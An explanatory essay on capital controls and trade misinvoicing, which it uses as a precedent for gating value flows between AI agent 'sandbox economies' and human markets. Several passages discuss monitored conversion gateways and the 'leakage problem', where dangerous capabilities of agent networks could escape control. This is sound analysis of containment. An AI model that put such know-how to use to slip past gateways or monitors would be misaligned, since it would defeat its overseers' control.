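# Capital controls as a precedent for limiting value flow between AI agent economies and human markets

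## Capital controls and the border of an AI agent economy

Capital controls are rules, taxes or bans that limit the movement of money for investment, lending or saving across a country's border. Governments imposed strict controls at the outbreak of the First World War, relaxed them in the 1920s, tightened them again after the crash of 1929 and routinely kept them for some twenty-five years after the Second World War. Most rich countries dropped theirs between the early 1970s and about 1990. Many poorer countries never did, and some governments have reimposed controls in a crisis, as Malaysia did in 1998 and Iceland in 2008. The International Monetary Fund's *Annual Report on Exchange Arrangements and Exchange Restrictions* (2024) covers the capital controls and payment restrictions of all the fund's roughly 190 member countries.

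A country with capital controls usually keeps trading with the rest of the world, so officials have to distinguish payments for goods from the money the controls are meant to keep in. Artificial intelligence researchers have recently described a similar border for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks, including purchases, for a person or firm with little supervision. As agents begin to deal with one another, one proposal is to give them their own markets, connected to the human economy only at controlled points. Whoever ran those points would have to decide which payments to let through, and would soon face people trying to disguise one kind of payment as another. Finance ministries have about a century of experience with both problems.

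### A household and an exporter

Take an imaginary country whose currency is the crown. The government holds the crown at ten to the US dollar and decides who may buy dollars and why. (Every figure about this country is an invention.)

A family there has a daughter at a university abroad, which charges $8,000 a year. The parents must buy the dollars from an authorised intermediary, not from a neighbour. This is a bank or other firm licensed to convert currency on condition that it checks its customers' reasons. The clerk looks at the university's invoice, takes 80,000 crowns, sends the $8,000 and reports the sale to the authorities. For the summer holiday, the family shows its tickets and gets a fixed allowance per traveller. Real allowances could be small. At one point in the 1960s, a British holidaymaker could take no more than £50 out of the country. The bank will also send a modest monthly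 sum to a grandmother who lives abroad, but the clerk refuses when the parents ask for $50,000 to buy a flat near the university.

The clerk is sorting the dollars by purpose, since those for the flat are no different from those for the tuition. Tuition, travel and the grandmother's allowance are current transactions, which are payments for goods, services and income, along with ordinary family support. The flat is a capital transaction, which moves money to acquire or dispose of an asset or a debt. For IMF members, the legal version of this distinction comes from the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, the treaty that a conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, adopted in July 1944. The *Articles* count as current all payments "not for the purpose of transferring capital", including payments due in connection with foreign trade and services, interest on loans, net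 income from other investments, and "moderate remittances for family living expenses".

That definition depends largely on convention. Economists often class the repayment of a loan as a capital item, while the treaty counts repayments "of moderate amount" as current. Because the treaty uses the word "moderate", someone also has to judge when a gift to a relative has become a way of moving the family's savings.

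Suppose a firm in the same country sells $200,000 worth of pumps to a buyer abroad. Without controls, it could keep the money in a foreign account indefinitely. With them, it may face a repatriation requirement, which obliges it to bring the dollars home, and a surrender requirement, which obliges it to sell them for crowns, leaving it with two million crowns in a domestic bank. The banking system can sell foreign currency to households, including the dollars for the daughter's tuition, only because exporters have handed it over. When the firm later needs $60,000 of foreign steel, it gets dollars back by showing the supply contract and the customs declaration, a form stating what goods crossed the border and their value. If it wants to buy a foreign warehouse, it is in the same position as the parents with their flat.

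Exchange controls are rules on who may buy or sell foreign currency, at what rate and for what purpose. They are a common way of enforcing capital controls, because a person who cannot get foreign currency has trouble buying foreign assets. The two terms overlap but are not synonyms. Exchange controls also affect permitted payments, such as those for foreign tuition or imported steel, because a bank has to check these to find forbidden ones, such as a payment for a flat abroad.

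Checking a payment is legally different from limiting it, however. The IMF, in *The International Monetary Fund and Current Account Convertibility*, separates exchange controls in general from the narrower class of exchange restrictions. A bank that asks for the university's invoice applies a control. If a ceiling then stops the family from getting the full $8,000, or if officials unduly delay the paperwork, the control becomes a restriction, and a member country needs the IMF's approval to restrict current payments. A fixed allowance may not count as a restriction if banks pay automatically up to the limit and the authorities approve anything above it once the applicant shows that the purpose is genuine. The limit is then only indicative, but the public must know this, because an unexplained limit deters people from applying and so restricts payments in practice. The IMF applied the same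 reasoning to a country that forbade its residents to use credit cards abroad. It found no restriction, because travellers could still pay with banknotes and travellers' cheques.

Convertibility is the right to exchange one currency for another, either in full or only for stated purposes. The crown is convertible for current transactions but not for capital ones. The Bretton Woods rules allow roughly this arrangement. Members agree to leave current payments free, but the IMF decided in 1956 that they may regulate capital movements "for any reason".

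### Three aims that do not fit together

One family buying a flat abroad makes no difference to a government, but governments face trouble when everybody has a reason to move money abroad at once. A government can create that reason just by setting its own interest rate.

Suppose the country falls into a slump, and the central bank cuts its interest rate to 2 per cent to encourage borrowing, while deposits in dollars pay 5 per cent. If capital moves freely, anyone with good credit can borrow a million crowns at home, change them into $100,000 and deposit the dollars. A year later the deposit is worth $105,000, or 1,050,000 crowns. The borrower repays 1,020,000 crowns, including interest, and keeps 30,000, having put up no money and run no risk as long as the exchange rate holds.

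The trade is profitable for everyone, so everyone wants dollars. To keep the price at ten crowns, the central bank must sell dollars to anyone who asks, and its supply is limited. Before it runs out, it has to give something up. It can raise its interest rate to 5 per cent, which ends the trade but also ends its effort against the slump. It can let the crown fall, and lose the fixed rate on which the pump-maker based its prices. Or it can stop people from changing crowns into dollars for this purpose, which is a capital control. If its interest rate is above the foreign level instead, money flows in, the central bank has to create crowns to buy the dollars, and the extra crowns push the interest rate back down.

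Economists call this the trilemma, or the impossible trinity. A country can have any two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an interest rate of its own, but it cannot keep all three for long. The reasoning fits in one line. If capital moves freely, then approximately

*i* = *i\** + *d*,

where *i* is the interest rate at home, *i\** the rate abroad, and *d* the yearly fall that people expect in the home currency. A fixed exchange rate that people believe in makes *d* zero, so *i* must equal *i\**. A capital control lets the two rates differ by cutting off the trades that would pull them together.

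Savers pay for that freedom, because the family's deposit earns 2 per cent when it could have earned 5. The three-point gap also rewards anyone who gets round the rules. An imperfect control can still work if evasion costs enough. If evasion costs 4 per cent of the sum, someone who plans to keep money abroad for one year will not bother, but someone who plans to keep it there for five years stands to gain about 15 per cent before that cost and will probably evade the control.

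### An economy for agents, and its border

Governments imposed capital controls on economies that already existed, but the AI agent economy is still taking shape, and its border is one of the things its designers might choose. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out that choice in *Virtual Agent Economies* (September 2025), where they use the name "sandbox economy" for "a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another". In software, a sandbox is a closed space where a program can run without harming anything outside it.

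In one of their examples, two people have each asked an AI assistant to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way because its user cares more about other things, and the other pays it in a currency that the agents use among themselves. The assistant that gave way can then spend what it earned on a request that matters more to its user. In another example, a robot pays a second robot, which is closer, for the time and energy that a job takes.

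*Virtual Agent Economies* classifies agent economies by permeability and origin. Permeability is how far events inside an agent economy can influence the economy outside, and the reverse. An agent economy's origin is intentional if somebody built it for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, or emergent if it grew up as people adopted agents in large numbers.

An emergent and fully permeable sandbox amounts to agents taking part in the existing economy and spending ordinary money there. Tomašev and colleagues think this is roughly where things are heading unless someone intervenes. The opposite case is a sealed market that researchers build to observe agents. Early proposals were for AI sandboxes that were intentional and permeable. Some separation could also arise without a designer, for instance if people and agents found it awkward to pay one another.

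The main argument for a border is that it could stop an accident among AI agents from spreading into the wider economy. The DeepMind group warn of an accident like the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. Yet the group do not want to close the border, because "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". People want agents to get things done for them, which requires dealing with humans and businesses that charge in ordinary money.

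Permeability is a matter of degree, and Tomašev and colleagues treat it as a collective property that results from many people's choices. This makes it hard to reduce deliberately, because anyone who wants a less permeable market has to persuade others to go along. Permeability also depends on how much of all economic activity ends up passing through the sandbox. A government that imposes capital controls starts from a stronger position because it has a territory, its own currency and the power to withdraw a bank's licence.

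The DeepMind researchers suggest exploring bespoke currencies for AI agents, which would partly insulate everything else from the agents' very fast dealings. Here, "agent credit" means money for use between AI agents that can be converted into ordinary money only under rules. A firm might buy credit to give its agents a budget for computing, or turn credit back into dollars so that they could act in the outside world. Rules would have to keep these exchanges from defeating the purpose of the currency or making the sandbox more permeable than its designers intended, and people might have to oversee some of the conversions. The researchers don't propose an exchange rate or a list of permitted purposes.

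Besides guarding against contagion, such rules would protect policies inside the agent market, much as capital controls protect a country's interest rate. The same paper considers one such policy, which would give every user an equal starting sum of agent currency so that all assistants could bid for scarce resources, such as computing power, with equal means. The scheme draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that a division is fair if nobody would prefer another person's bundle of goods to their own. Free conversion would defeat the scheme, because the rich would buy more currency with dollars, and the equal grant would be worth only its price in cash.

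Three months later, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) returned to the border in *Distributional AGI Safety*, this time concerned that a network of ordinary agents might together become capable enough to be hard to control. They argue that full insulation would protect best against this but make the market unrealistic, so they prefer a permeable sandbox in which designers define, monitor and gate every channel in and out. They call the remaining difficulty "the leakage problem". The market has economic value because it can affect the real world, but each channel through which it does so could also let out dangerous capabilities. In the study of capital controls, leakage means value that crosses the border despite the rules. The two senses are distinct, though one poorly monitored channel could allow both.

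Put side by side, the two borders have parts that do similar jobs.

| Country with capital controls | Sandbox economy with a guarded border | Job |
|---|---|---|
| National currency | Agent credit | Circulates inside; leaves only by conversion |
| Bank acting as authorised intermediary | Conversion gateway | Changes the money and checks the reason |
| Customs declaration | Invoice for an agent's service | Gives evidence that a payment has a real transaction behind it |
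| Foreign-exchange regulator | Whoever runs the gateway | Writes the rules, grants access, answers for failures |

The pairs match by function, some more loosely than others. For example, a customs officer can open a crate of pumps, but an invoice for an hour of an agent's analysis involves no physical goods that the officer could inspect.

The DeepMind group's *Virtual Agent Economies* does not mention capital controls, exchange controls or the Bretton Woods system. It draws its parallels from high-frequency trading and from community currencies, the local money that towns and associations issue to encourage trade and mutual help among their members. Tomašev and colleagues come closest to a capital control when they discuss community currencies. One set of design principles they review would forbid exchanging a community currency for other money, to keep its benefits local, and they note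 a less strict version that would hold exchange "at a fairly low limit". In the December paper, Tomašev and colleagues borrow the Tobin tax from financial regulation. The economist James Tobin proposed this small charge on each transaction for currency exchange. They would levy it on dealings between agents to discourage floods of automated requests, so it would apply inside the market and not to conversion at its edge.

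## Choosing which flows to limit and by what means

A government that limits capital flows usually has one of three purposes. It may want to hold its exchange rate steady while setting its own interest rate, which the trilemma rules out when capital moves freely. It may want to stop a run, in which residents and foreigners all try to sell the currency at once. Or it may want to slow large inflows because it fears the money will leave as quickly as it came.

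The purpose of a control determines whether it should limit outflows or inflows. In a run, officials have to keep money from leaving. Malaysia did so in September 1998, when it ordered ringgit held offshore to be brought home and made foreigners wait twelve months before taking out the proceeds of Malaysian securities. Argentina did so in December 2001, when it limited bank withdrawals and transfers of dollars. In a surge, officials have to keep money out, or at least make it expensive to bring in. A government guarding its interest rate may need to limit outflows if that rate is below the foreign one, or inflows if it is above.

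*Capital Controls* (Magud, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2011) lists four fears that lead policymakers to restrict inflows. Policymakers worry that the currency will rise and price exporters out of foreign markets, that "hot money" will leave suddenly, that even long-term investment will arrive in amounts the financial system cannot absorb, and that the central bank will lose control of interest rates. These fears do not all apply to the same flows. Exporters hurt by a strong currency suffer as much from foreign investment in a factory as from foreign purchases of three-month bills, while a bank supervisor worried about sudden withdrawals cares mostly about the bills.

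Economists have ranked the flows by the danger that worries the supervisor. Debt in foreign currency comes first, because the borrower owes the same number of dollars however far its own currency falls. Debt in local currency comes next, then shares, whose foreign owners take part of the loss when the economy does badly. Direct investment comes last, because a factory is hard to withdraw quickly. A team at the IMF proposed in 2010 that governments restrict flows in roughly that order. In *Capital Controls*, Klein (2012) compared this advice with what governments had done. Between 1995 and 2010, twelve of the 44 countries in the sample newly imposed inflow controls, 23 times in all, and only five of those cases fitted even a loose version of the ranking. Klein acknowledges that many of these governments may have been thinking about their exporters, in which case they had no reason to follow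 it.

Ghosh and Qureshi (2016) argue from the historical record in *What's In a Name* that controls on capital outflows have given controls on inflows a bad name too. Governments have used outflow controls more widely and more strictly than inflow controls, often to prop up a failed policy, to stop people from fleeing an autocratic regime with their savings, or to trap those savings during a crisis. For example, when Thailand introduced a new control on inflows in December 2006, investors reacted so badly that the government promptly reversed it.

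### One borrower's loan and everybody's crisis

In the 1990s most economists thought that a country gained by letting capital in freely. Foreign money can pay for investment that local savings cannot cover, and savers can spread their risks. The East Asian crisis of 1997–98 shook that confidence because it struck economies that had seemed fairly well governed. Since then theorists have developed a narrower case for controls, which Erten, Korinek and Ocampo bring together in *Capital Controls* (2021). That case depends on whether a borrower pays the full cost of borrowing, not on whether capital flows are good or bad in general.

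Suppose a developer borrows dollars abroad to buy land. The purchase raises land prices, which lets other landowners borrow more against their land, and some do. Then the foreign lenders demand repayment and the developer has to sell. Land prices fall, the other owners' land no longer covers their loans, and they have to sell too. Meanwhile the local currency falls, so dollar debts take more of it to repay. The developer considered the risk of going bankrupt but had no reason to consider the damage to the other landowners, which economists call an externality. Korinek compares the borrower to a driver who ignores a car's contribution to the city's smog.

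Erten and colleagues put this into a model with two periods. People borrow in the first and repay in the second. Write *u′*(*c*₀) for the value of a little more spending now and *u′*(*c*₁) for its value later. If the interest rate just offsets people's impatience, someone who borrows freely stops at the point where

*u′*(*c*₀) = *u′*(*c*₁).

Now suppose that each extra dollar the country owes costs its residents *e* dollars between them in the second period. No single borrower can noticeably change the national total, so every borrower ignores *e*. A planner who borrowed on everyone's behalf would count it and stop sooner, where

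*u′*(*c*₀) = (1 + *e*) · *u′*(*c*₁).

If a tax takes a fraction *t* = *e*/(1 + *e*) of each loan, private borrowers borrow the amount the planner would choose. With *e* at two cents, the tax is just under 2 per cent. The government returns the revenue in equal sums, so the tax changes how much people borrow without making them poorer on average. In the model, capping each person's borrowing at the planner's amount has the same effect.

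The taxes that come out of such models are small. Among the estimates Klein collects, Korinek's for Indonesia are 0.44 per cent on rupiah debt and 1.54 per cent on dollar debt. Bianchi and Mendoza calculated about 1 per cent for the United States, and Bianchi calculated 3.6 per cent for Argentina if the tax rate never changes. The gain is small too. In Bianchi's Argentine model, correcting the externality was worth 0.135 per cent of people's consumption. Klein doubts that taxes of this size would stop anyone in a boom, when investors expect far larger profits. That is a serious objection if the aim is to hold the currency down. It matters less if the aim is to charge borrowers for the risk they add, because the government then has no target for how much they borrow.

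The main reply to the argument is that the externality is real but capital controls are the wrong remedy. Hyun Song Shin, then head of research at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, made this case in a speech covered in Equitable Growth's *Macro-prudential financial regulations versus capital controls*. In Shin's view, controls treat only a symptom, and the underlying problem is that banks lend too much on too little capital of their own and rely on foreign funds that may be withdrawn. A regulator can address that directly by making banks hold more capital or by capping the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house, whatever the lender's nationality. Economists call such rules macroprudential because they aim to keep the whole financial system safe.

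Two arguments for using capital controls rather than bank rules have gained weight in recent years. First, a poor country may lack the staff to supervise its banks closely, though it would also need staff to enforce the controls. Second, as the IMF (2022) pointed out, more borrowing now bypasses banks, for instance when a manufacturer sells dollar bonds directly to foreign investors. Bank rules cannot reach that loan, but a control at the border can. The case for controls therefore depends largely on how much of the dangerous borrowing passes through firms that a supervisor already watches. The two kinds of rule also overlap. If a central bank makes banks hold larger reserves against foreigners' deposits than against residents' deposits, the rule is a capital control because it discriminates by residence, and a macroprudential measure because it is meant to guard against a bank run.

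### What the treaty allows

The treaty limits which flows a government may restrict. Article VIII protects current payments, while Article VI permits controls on capital movements so long as they do not restrict current payments or unduly delay the settlement of commitments. Both articles are still in force.

John Maynard Keynes and Harry Dexter White, the British and American architects of the Bretton Woods system, wanted to restrict capital flows in order to protect trade. In the 1930s they had watched hot money cross borders and governments respond with tariffs and competitive devaluations. According to Ghosh and Qureshi, Keynes and White concluded that free trade would not survive alongside free capital movement, because a country losing money quickly would soon block imports as well. They originally planned for capital controls to be permanent, but New York bankers weakened the wording.

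Under the original text, the IMF could refuse its money to a member that was using it to meet "a large or sustained outflow of capital", and could ask that member to impose controls. Members also agreed to treat a currency contract as unenforceable at home if it broke another member's legitimate exchange controls. In principle, then, someone who evaded the crown's controls through a contract signed in another member country could not enforce it there. Freedom for current payments came late. Members could keep restrictions on them through a post-war transitional period with no fixed end, and had to consult the IMF about them each year only after the IMF had been operating for five years. Most of Western Europe formally gave up the exemption in 1961.

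In 2010 the IMF acknowledged that capital flows, unlike trade in goods and services, had no accepted "rules of the game". It blamed ambiguity in its own treaty, disagreement among members and a failed attempt to settle the matter in the late 1990s. Some countries have signed investment treaties with the United States that limit their use of controls.

The IMF eventually settled on a position to guide its own advice, which it called the Institutional View. The IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2012) records the board's discussion of it on 16 November 2012. The view starts from a presumption that capital flows bring substantial benefits, but it accepts limited use of "capital flow management measures", the IMF's name for measures designed to limit capital flows, against surges of inflows and disruptive outflows. These measures were not to replace needed changes in interest rates, budgets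 or the exchange rate.

Under its 2012 Institutional View, the IMF would endorse a government's inflow controls only once a surge was under way. In March 2022 the board widened this to let governments act in advance, even without a surge, against debt inflows that have built up a danger to the whole financial system, according to the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2022). By then, the IMF had new research on how policies work together and a critical review of its past advice by its own evaluation office, as its *Review of The Institutional View* (2022) describes.

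The typical danger is a currency mismatch. Suppose a firm earns crowns but owes a million dollars, which is ten million crowns at ten crowns to the dollar. If the crown falls to fifteen, the firm owes fifteen million, and its income has not changed. Thousands of firms can build up such mismatches over a decade without a single month of unusual inflows. The board will also accept early action over debt in local currency, in narrow and exceptional circumstances. The IMF's *The Institutional View on Liberalization and Management of Capital Flows* lists the conditions the measures must meet: officials should target them, match them to the risk, publish them and keep them as temporary as possible.

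The IMF's directors left several matters for later research, including outflow controls outside a crisis, controls with social or political aims, and the effects of digitalisation. They also excluded some measures from assessment under the Institutional View, including those that governments adopt purely for national security or to implement agreed standards against money laundering. The Institutional View guides the IMF's advice but does not affect a member's right to control capital under Article VI.

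### Six kinds of instrument

The bluntest tool is a ban, which officials usually soften with permits. In January 1994 Malaysia forbade its residents to sell short-term money-market paper to foreigners, and lifted the rule that August. A ban is quick to impose and requires no calculation. It also works better than any charge during a run, because someone who expects the currency to lose a third of its value next week will pay a 5 per cent tax to get out. Permits let officials approve the flows they want, such as a loan for a power station, but an official has to judge each application, and applicants have a strong incentive to lobby.

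An annual quota lets each person or firm move a set amount a year without explaining why. The best-known example is China's limit of $50,000 a year for individuals. In 2010 the Philippines doubled, to $60 million, the amount of foreign currency that each resident could buy from banks in a year for investment abroad. A quota can also cap a total. In 1991 Indonesia required prior approval for state-related commercial borrowing abroad and set annual ceilings on new loans for five years. Quotas are cheap to run and treat everyone alike, and officials know the most that can legally leave. They also encourage people to trade allowances, because most people never use theirs and a few want far more than one.

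A tax lets investors move money without permission if they pay, and it raises revenue. Brazil began charging foreigners 2 per cent on purchases of shares and bonds in October 2009. In October 2010 it raised the rate on bonds twice, to 4 and then 6 per cent. But the finance ministry also had to tax whatever could substitute for a bond, so that month it raised the charge on margin deposits for derivatives, contracts whose value follows that of another asset, from 0.38 to 6 per cent.

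In the model of Erten and colleagues, a tax and a ceiling are equivalent because the planner knows exactly how much people will borrow at each price. A finance ministry lacks that knowledge, so if it sets a tax, it must wait to see how much money comes in, and if it sets a ceiling, it must wait to see how much people will pay, including in bribes, for a place under it. Magud and colleagues add that the tax equivalent to a given ceiling depends on how much short-term money is flowing in when the controls start, so a tax that matched a ceiling last year may not match it this year.

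A government can also make investors use a separate exchange rate. South Africa did this to foreign investors through the financial rand for most of the period from 1979 to 1995, and before that through similar schemes under other names. A foreigner who sold South African shares received financial rand. The central bank would not change these into dollars at the ordinary rate, so the seller had to sell them to another foreigner who wanted to invest in South Africa, at whatever price the two could agree on.

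Suppose the country with the crown ran such a scheme. A foreign owner sells a building for a million crowns, worth $100,000 at the official rate, but the only buyers for "financial crowns" will pay $80,000. The seller accepts the 20% loss and leaves, and the buyer gets a million crowns' worth of the country's assets for $80,000. One foreign investor has replaced another, and the central bank has spent no dollars. A panic among foreign investors therefore lowers the price of financial crowns instead of draining the reserves. The discount also attracts new investors. It was a strong attraction in South Africa, where investors could buy at the financial rate and take out their interest and dividends at the better commercial rate.

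Britain ran a similar scheme in reverse, for its own residents. Until 1979 a British investor who wanted American shares generally had to buy "investment dollars" from a pool, at a premium over the official rate. The pool was supplied mainly by other British investors who had sold foreign securities, so buyers as a group could spend abroad only about what sellers had brought back. From 1965 until the late 1970s the Treasury also made sellers hand over a quarter of their proceeds at the official rate, without the premium, which slowly moved currency from the pool into the reserves. Both schemes have the advantage of needing no tax rate or quota, because the price moves until buyers and sellers match. Their weakness is that anyone who can pass off an investment as trade gets the better of the two prices. They are also legally delicate, because the IMF's original Articles forbade multiple currency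 practices unless the treaty authorised them or the IMF approved.

The last instrument is an approved channel with a cap on the total. China began letting foreign institutions buy shares on its mainland exchanges in 2002, through licensed investors with quotas. In 2014 it added a link between the Hong Kong and Shanghai exchanges, at first with both a daily limit and an overall one. Investors who sell shares bought through the link get the proceeds back in Hong Kong by the same route, and cannot put them into a flat or a bank deposit on the mainland. With only a few channels to monitor, a regulator can see who is using each one and raise their caps gradually. But outsiders without access lose out, and so does the economy if no channel reaches the best investment.

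### Chile's interest-free deposit

The instrument that economists have studied most closely is Chile's unremunerated reserve requirement, known there as the *encaje*, which was something between a tax and a rule. From June 1991, Chile required firms that borrowed abroad to leave 20 per cent of the loan at the central bank for a year, without interest. It raised the share to 30 per cent in May 1992 and dropped the scheme in 1998. Under the scheme, anyone could still bring in money for any length of time.

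Suppose an investor brings in $100 when foreign interest rates are 6 per cent. The central bank holds $30 of it for a year without interest, leaving $70 to invest. The $30 would have earned $1.80 abroad, so the investor needs to earn about 2.6 per cent more on the $70 to make up the loss. If the investor leaves after one month, the central bank still keeps the $30 for the full year, so the $70 has to earn the same $1.80 in a single month, at a yearly rate of almost 31 per cent. Over five years, the same loss works out at about half a per cent a year.

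In general, if the investor deposits a share *u* for *h* months, foreign interest is *i* and the money stays *k* months, the yearly cost is approximately

[*u*/(1 − *u*)] · *i* · (*h*/*k*).

The fraction *u*/(1 − *u*) is the deposit relative to the money the investor can use, and *h*/*k* spreads the cost over the length of the stay. The formula ignores compounding and assumes that the investor could otherwise earn, or has to pay, the foreign rate on the deposit. With *i* at 6 per cent and *h* at twelve months, it gives these yearly costs:

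| Length of stay | 20% deposit | 30% deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18.0% | 30.9% |
| 3 months | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| 1 year | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 5 years | 0.3% | 0.5% |

If Chilean assets pay four percentage points more than foreign ones, an investor facing the 30 per cent deposit breaks even after a little under eight months. Anyone planning a shorter stay is better off investing at home, so the deposit discourages short-term investment without officials having to ask investors how long they plan to stay. For a one-year loan, the cost of 2.6 per cent is in the same range as the taxes that the externality models recommend for foreign debt, but for a one-month loan the annualised cost is many times higher.

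Colombia tried to get the same result by varying the deposit rate with the loan's maturity. From August 1994 it required a deposit of 140 per cent of the loan for money borrowed for 30 days or less, falling to 42.8 per cent for five-year loans, and the central bank held the deposit for as long as the loan lasted. The Chilean version has the advantage of needing only one rate, because the heavier burden on short loans follows from the arithmetic.

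Magud and colleagues tabulated studies of Chile's deposit requirement. Nearly all that looked at maturities found that it shifted borrowing towards longer terms, though some found only a short-lived shift. Four studies found that it reduced total inflows, three of them only for a short time, and five found no reduction. Most found that it did not relieve pressure on the exchange rate, while six out of seven concluded that it gave the central bank more room to set interest rates, at least for a while.

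A change in the mix with no clear change in the total is what one might expect from the cost table, since an investor can avoid most of the cost by staying longer. Magud and colleagues reach a similar result with a model of foreign investors who divide their money between short-term and long-term assets. The share *x* that they put into short-term assets is

*x* = (*r*ₛ − *r*ₗ)/(*Φσ*²) + *α*,

where *r*ₛ and *r*ₗ are the expected returns on short-term and long-term assets, *Φ* is the investors' dislike of risk, *σ*² measures how much the two returns vary against each other, and *α* is the share they would choose if they cared only about keeping risk low. A control lowers *r*ₛ, so *x* falls. But *x* is a share, and the model does not fix the amount it is a share of. Depending on how strongly short-term flows respond to the total, an identical control can lower, raise or leave unchanged the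 amount of money that comes in. The economists built the model to make sense of the mixed findings, so it is an explanation of the Chilean evidence and adds nothing to it.

### What the survey found elsewhere

Chile is one of several cases in that survey, which covers more than 30 studies of controls in Brazil, Colombia, the Czech Republic, Malaysia, Spain, Thailand and other countries. The studies are hard to compare because each researcher defined success differently. Magud and colleagues therefore checked whether each study found that controls reduced the volume of flows, lengthened their maturity, relieved pressure on the exchange rate, and made monetary policy more independent. They scored a yes as 1, a no as −1, and a question the study did not address as 0, then averaged the scores for each country. They also calculated averages weighted by statistical rigour, giving a purely descriptive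 study a tenth of the weight of one that formally tested its hypotheses.

Weighting can change a country's score a good deal. On inflows, Thailand scores 1.00 on all four questions before weighting and 0.10 after, because its record rests on one descriptive study. Chile averages 0.18 either way, since most studies of it use formal tests. The survey finds that controls on inflows tended to lengthen maturities and give the central bank more independence. It finds mixed evidence that they affected the exchange rate and little sign that they reduced net inflows.

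On outflow controls, Magud and colleagues write that "there is Malaysia and there is everybody else". Four of the five Malaysian studies found that the 1998 controls gave the central bank more freedom. In one of them, Kaplan and Rodrik compared Malaysia's recovery with those of South Korea, Thailand and Indonesia, which had turned to the IMF, measuring from the start of each country's crisis rather than by calendar date. Only one Malaysian study checked whether less money left the country. It found that outflows did fall, but the study was descriptive. In other countries, Magud and colleagues see little systematic evidence that outflow controls worked.

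The scoring has limits that its inventors acknowledge. A government that imposes controls is often reforming its banks and budget at the same time, and a study that attributes the reforms' effects to the controls still counts as a yes. A missing answer scores zero, so a country can also get a middling score because nobody asked the question.

### Walls and gates

Most countries in the survey had opened their borders to capital and then restricted them again. It deliberately excluded China and India, which had never opened fully. Klein's paper compares the two groups. Walls are controls that a country keeps for many years on most kinds of asset, and gates are narrower controls that it imposes when money surges in and lifts when the surge ends. In theory, gates are better, because a country with open gates gets all the benefits of foreign capital in calm times. In practice, they may work less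 well. Residents of a normally open country have experience with foreign markets and can evade a new control more easily, and its officials may not yet have built a surveillance system. Officials may also shut the gate too late, or find that people enjoying the boom will not let them shut it.

Klein used the IMF's annual reports to record whether each of 44 countries restricted inflows of six kinds of asset from 1995 to 2010. Apart from controls on direct investment, which governments usually impose for reasons such as national security, 16 countries were almost always open, 10 had walls, including China, India, Malaysia and South Africa, and 18 had gates at some point. Klein then compared how fast credit, bank lending and foreign debt grew in each group, along with economic output and the exchange rate.

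Klein found that the faster economic growth and slower credit growth of countries with walls disappeared once he allowed for income. On simple averages, the walled economies grew by 4.6 per cent a year and the other 34 by 2.7 per cent. From 2008 to 2010, in the worst of the global financial crisis, the figures were 4.1 and 0.5 per cent. Credit also grew more slowly in the walled economies, a sign of less dangerous booms. But these countries were much poorer, with an average income of $4,902 a head, against $17,387 in the group with gates and $27,054 in the open group, and poor countries have more room to catch up. Allowing for income reduced the growth advantage of walls from between 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points a year to zero or slightly below. Gates had shown little effect even before the adjustment.

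Some results held up. Among emerging economies, those with walls had a surge of foreign money in 12 per cent of the years observed, against 26 per cent for the rest, and a clear difference remained after adjusting for income. During the crisis years, gates on debt securities were associated with a currency about 3.4 per cent a year weaker than otherwise. Klein also looked at individual months. The US Federal Reserve signalled a new round of monetary easing in August 2010, and Brazil and South Korea repeatedly tightened their controls in response. Their currencies kept rising until the following July, much like that of Chile, which had not imposed controls.

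Two economists who commented on Klein's paper when it appeared thought it did not justify a conclusion against gates. Kristin Forbes pointed out that Klein's data are annual, while Brazil had raised its tax twice in one month. Her research with colleagues found that Brazil's tax changes affected inflows for about three months, an effect that would be hard to see in a yearly average. The same research suggested that controls also act as a signal to investors. When Brazil taxed foreigners' bonds, shareholders pulled back as well, though they did not have to pay the tax. This reaction may continue after the gate reopens.

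Iván Werning objected that comparing countries with and without gates can hide the gates' effect, because governments may shut them in response to expected inflows. Suppose one country expects three years of heavy inflows, shuts its gate and keeps its exchange rate steady, while another faces no inflows, does nothing and also has a steady exchange rate. Comparing the two would suggest that the gate did nothing. Klein had tried to avoid the problem by matching each year's results with the previous year's controls, but this does not help if the inflows last for several years. The same problem may explain one of Klein's results, that gates on debt securities went with more surges of foreign money, probably because governments shut them when money was already on its way.

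Werning also noted that the regressions cannot distinguish a gate that stops money without helping the economy from one that people evade. If evasion explains Klein's results, nobody has yet tested the theory behind gates, because the money the gates were meant to keep out got in anyway.

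## Leakage through trade: false invoices and fake transactions

Werning suspected that investors might be evading the gates that Klein studied. Trade gives them ample opportunity, because payments for it stay open. A bank that refuses to sell a family $50,000 to buy a flat abroad will sell the same amount to a steel importer. An investor can therefore get dollars by disguising an asset purchase as a steel purchase.

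Misstating the price of a real transaction is easier than inventing a transaction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the pump-maker in the country with the crown sells $200,000 worth of pumps but writes an invoice for $150,000. The foreign customer sends $150,000 to the firm's bank, which changes it into crowns, and pays the other $50,000 into an account that the firm's owner holds abroad. Customs officers see the pumps leave and the bank sees a payment that matches the invoice, but a quarter of the money from the sale stays abroad. An importer can overstate the price instead. If steel worth $60,000 arrives with a bill for $80,000, the bank sells the importer $80,000, and the supplier keeps $60,000 and passes the rest to the importer's foreign account. Both methods need the cooperation of a partner abroad, which is easiest to get from a sister company.

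Economists call this trade misinvoicing, which means stating a false price, quantity or transaction on a trade document, here in order to move money. It can bring money in as well as take it out. It also has motives that have nothing to do with capital, and Nitsch (2017), in *Trade Misinvoicing in Developing Countries*, sorts it into four types:

| False declaration | Way it moves money | Another reason to do it |
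|---|---|---|
| Export value too low | Out | Getting round limits on exports |
| Import value too high | Out | Reducing taxable profit |
| Export value too high | In | Collecting export subsidies |
| Import value too low | In | Paying less customs duty |

In the last case the importer pays the hidden part of the bill with money it already has abroad. The other reasons for false invoicing can be strong. In the early 1980s Turkey offered exporters tax rebates, cheap credit and better access to foreign currency, and firms responded by overstating their shipments or declaring exports that never took place. An economist looking only at the trade figures could have mistaken the false exports for a large inflow of foreign capital.

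### Two records of one shipment

Most shipments leave two official records, one in the exporting country and one in the importing country, which economists call mirror statistics. If an exporter lies to customs and the buyer reports truthfully, the two records will differ by the amount the exporter misstated.

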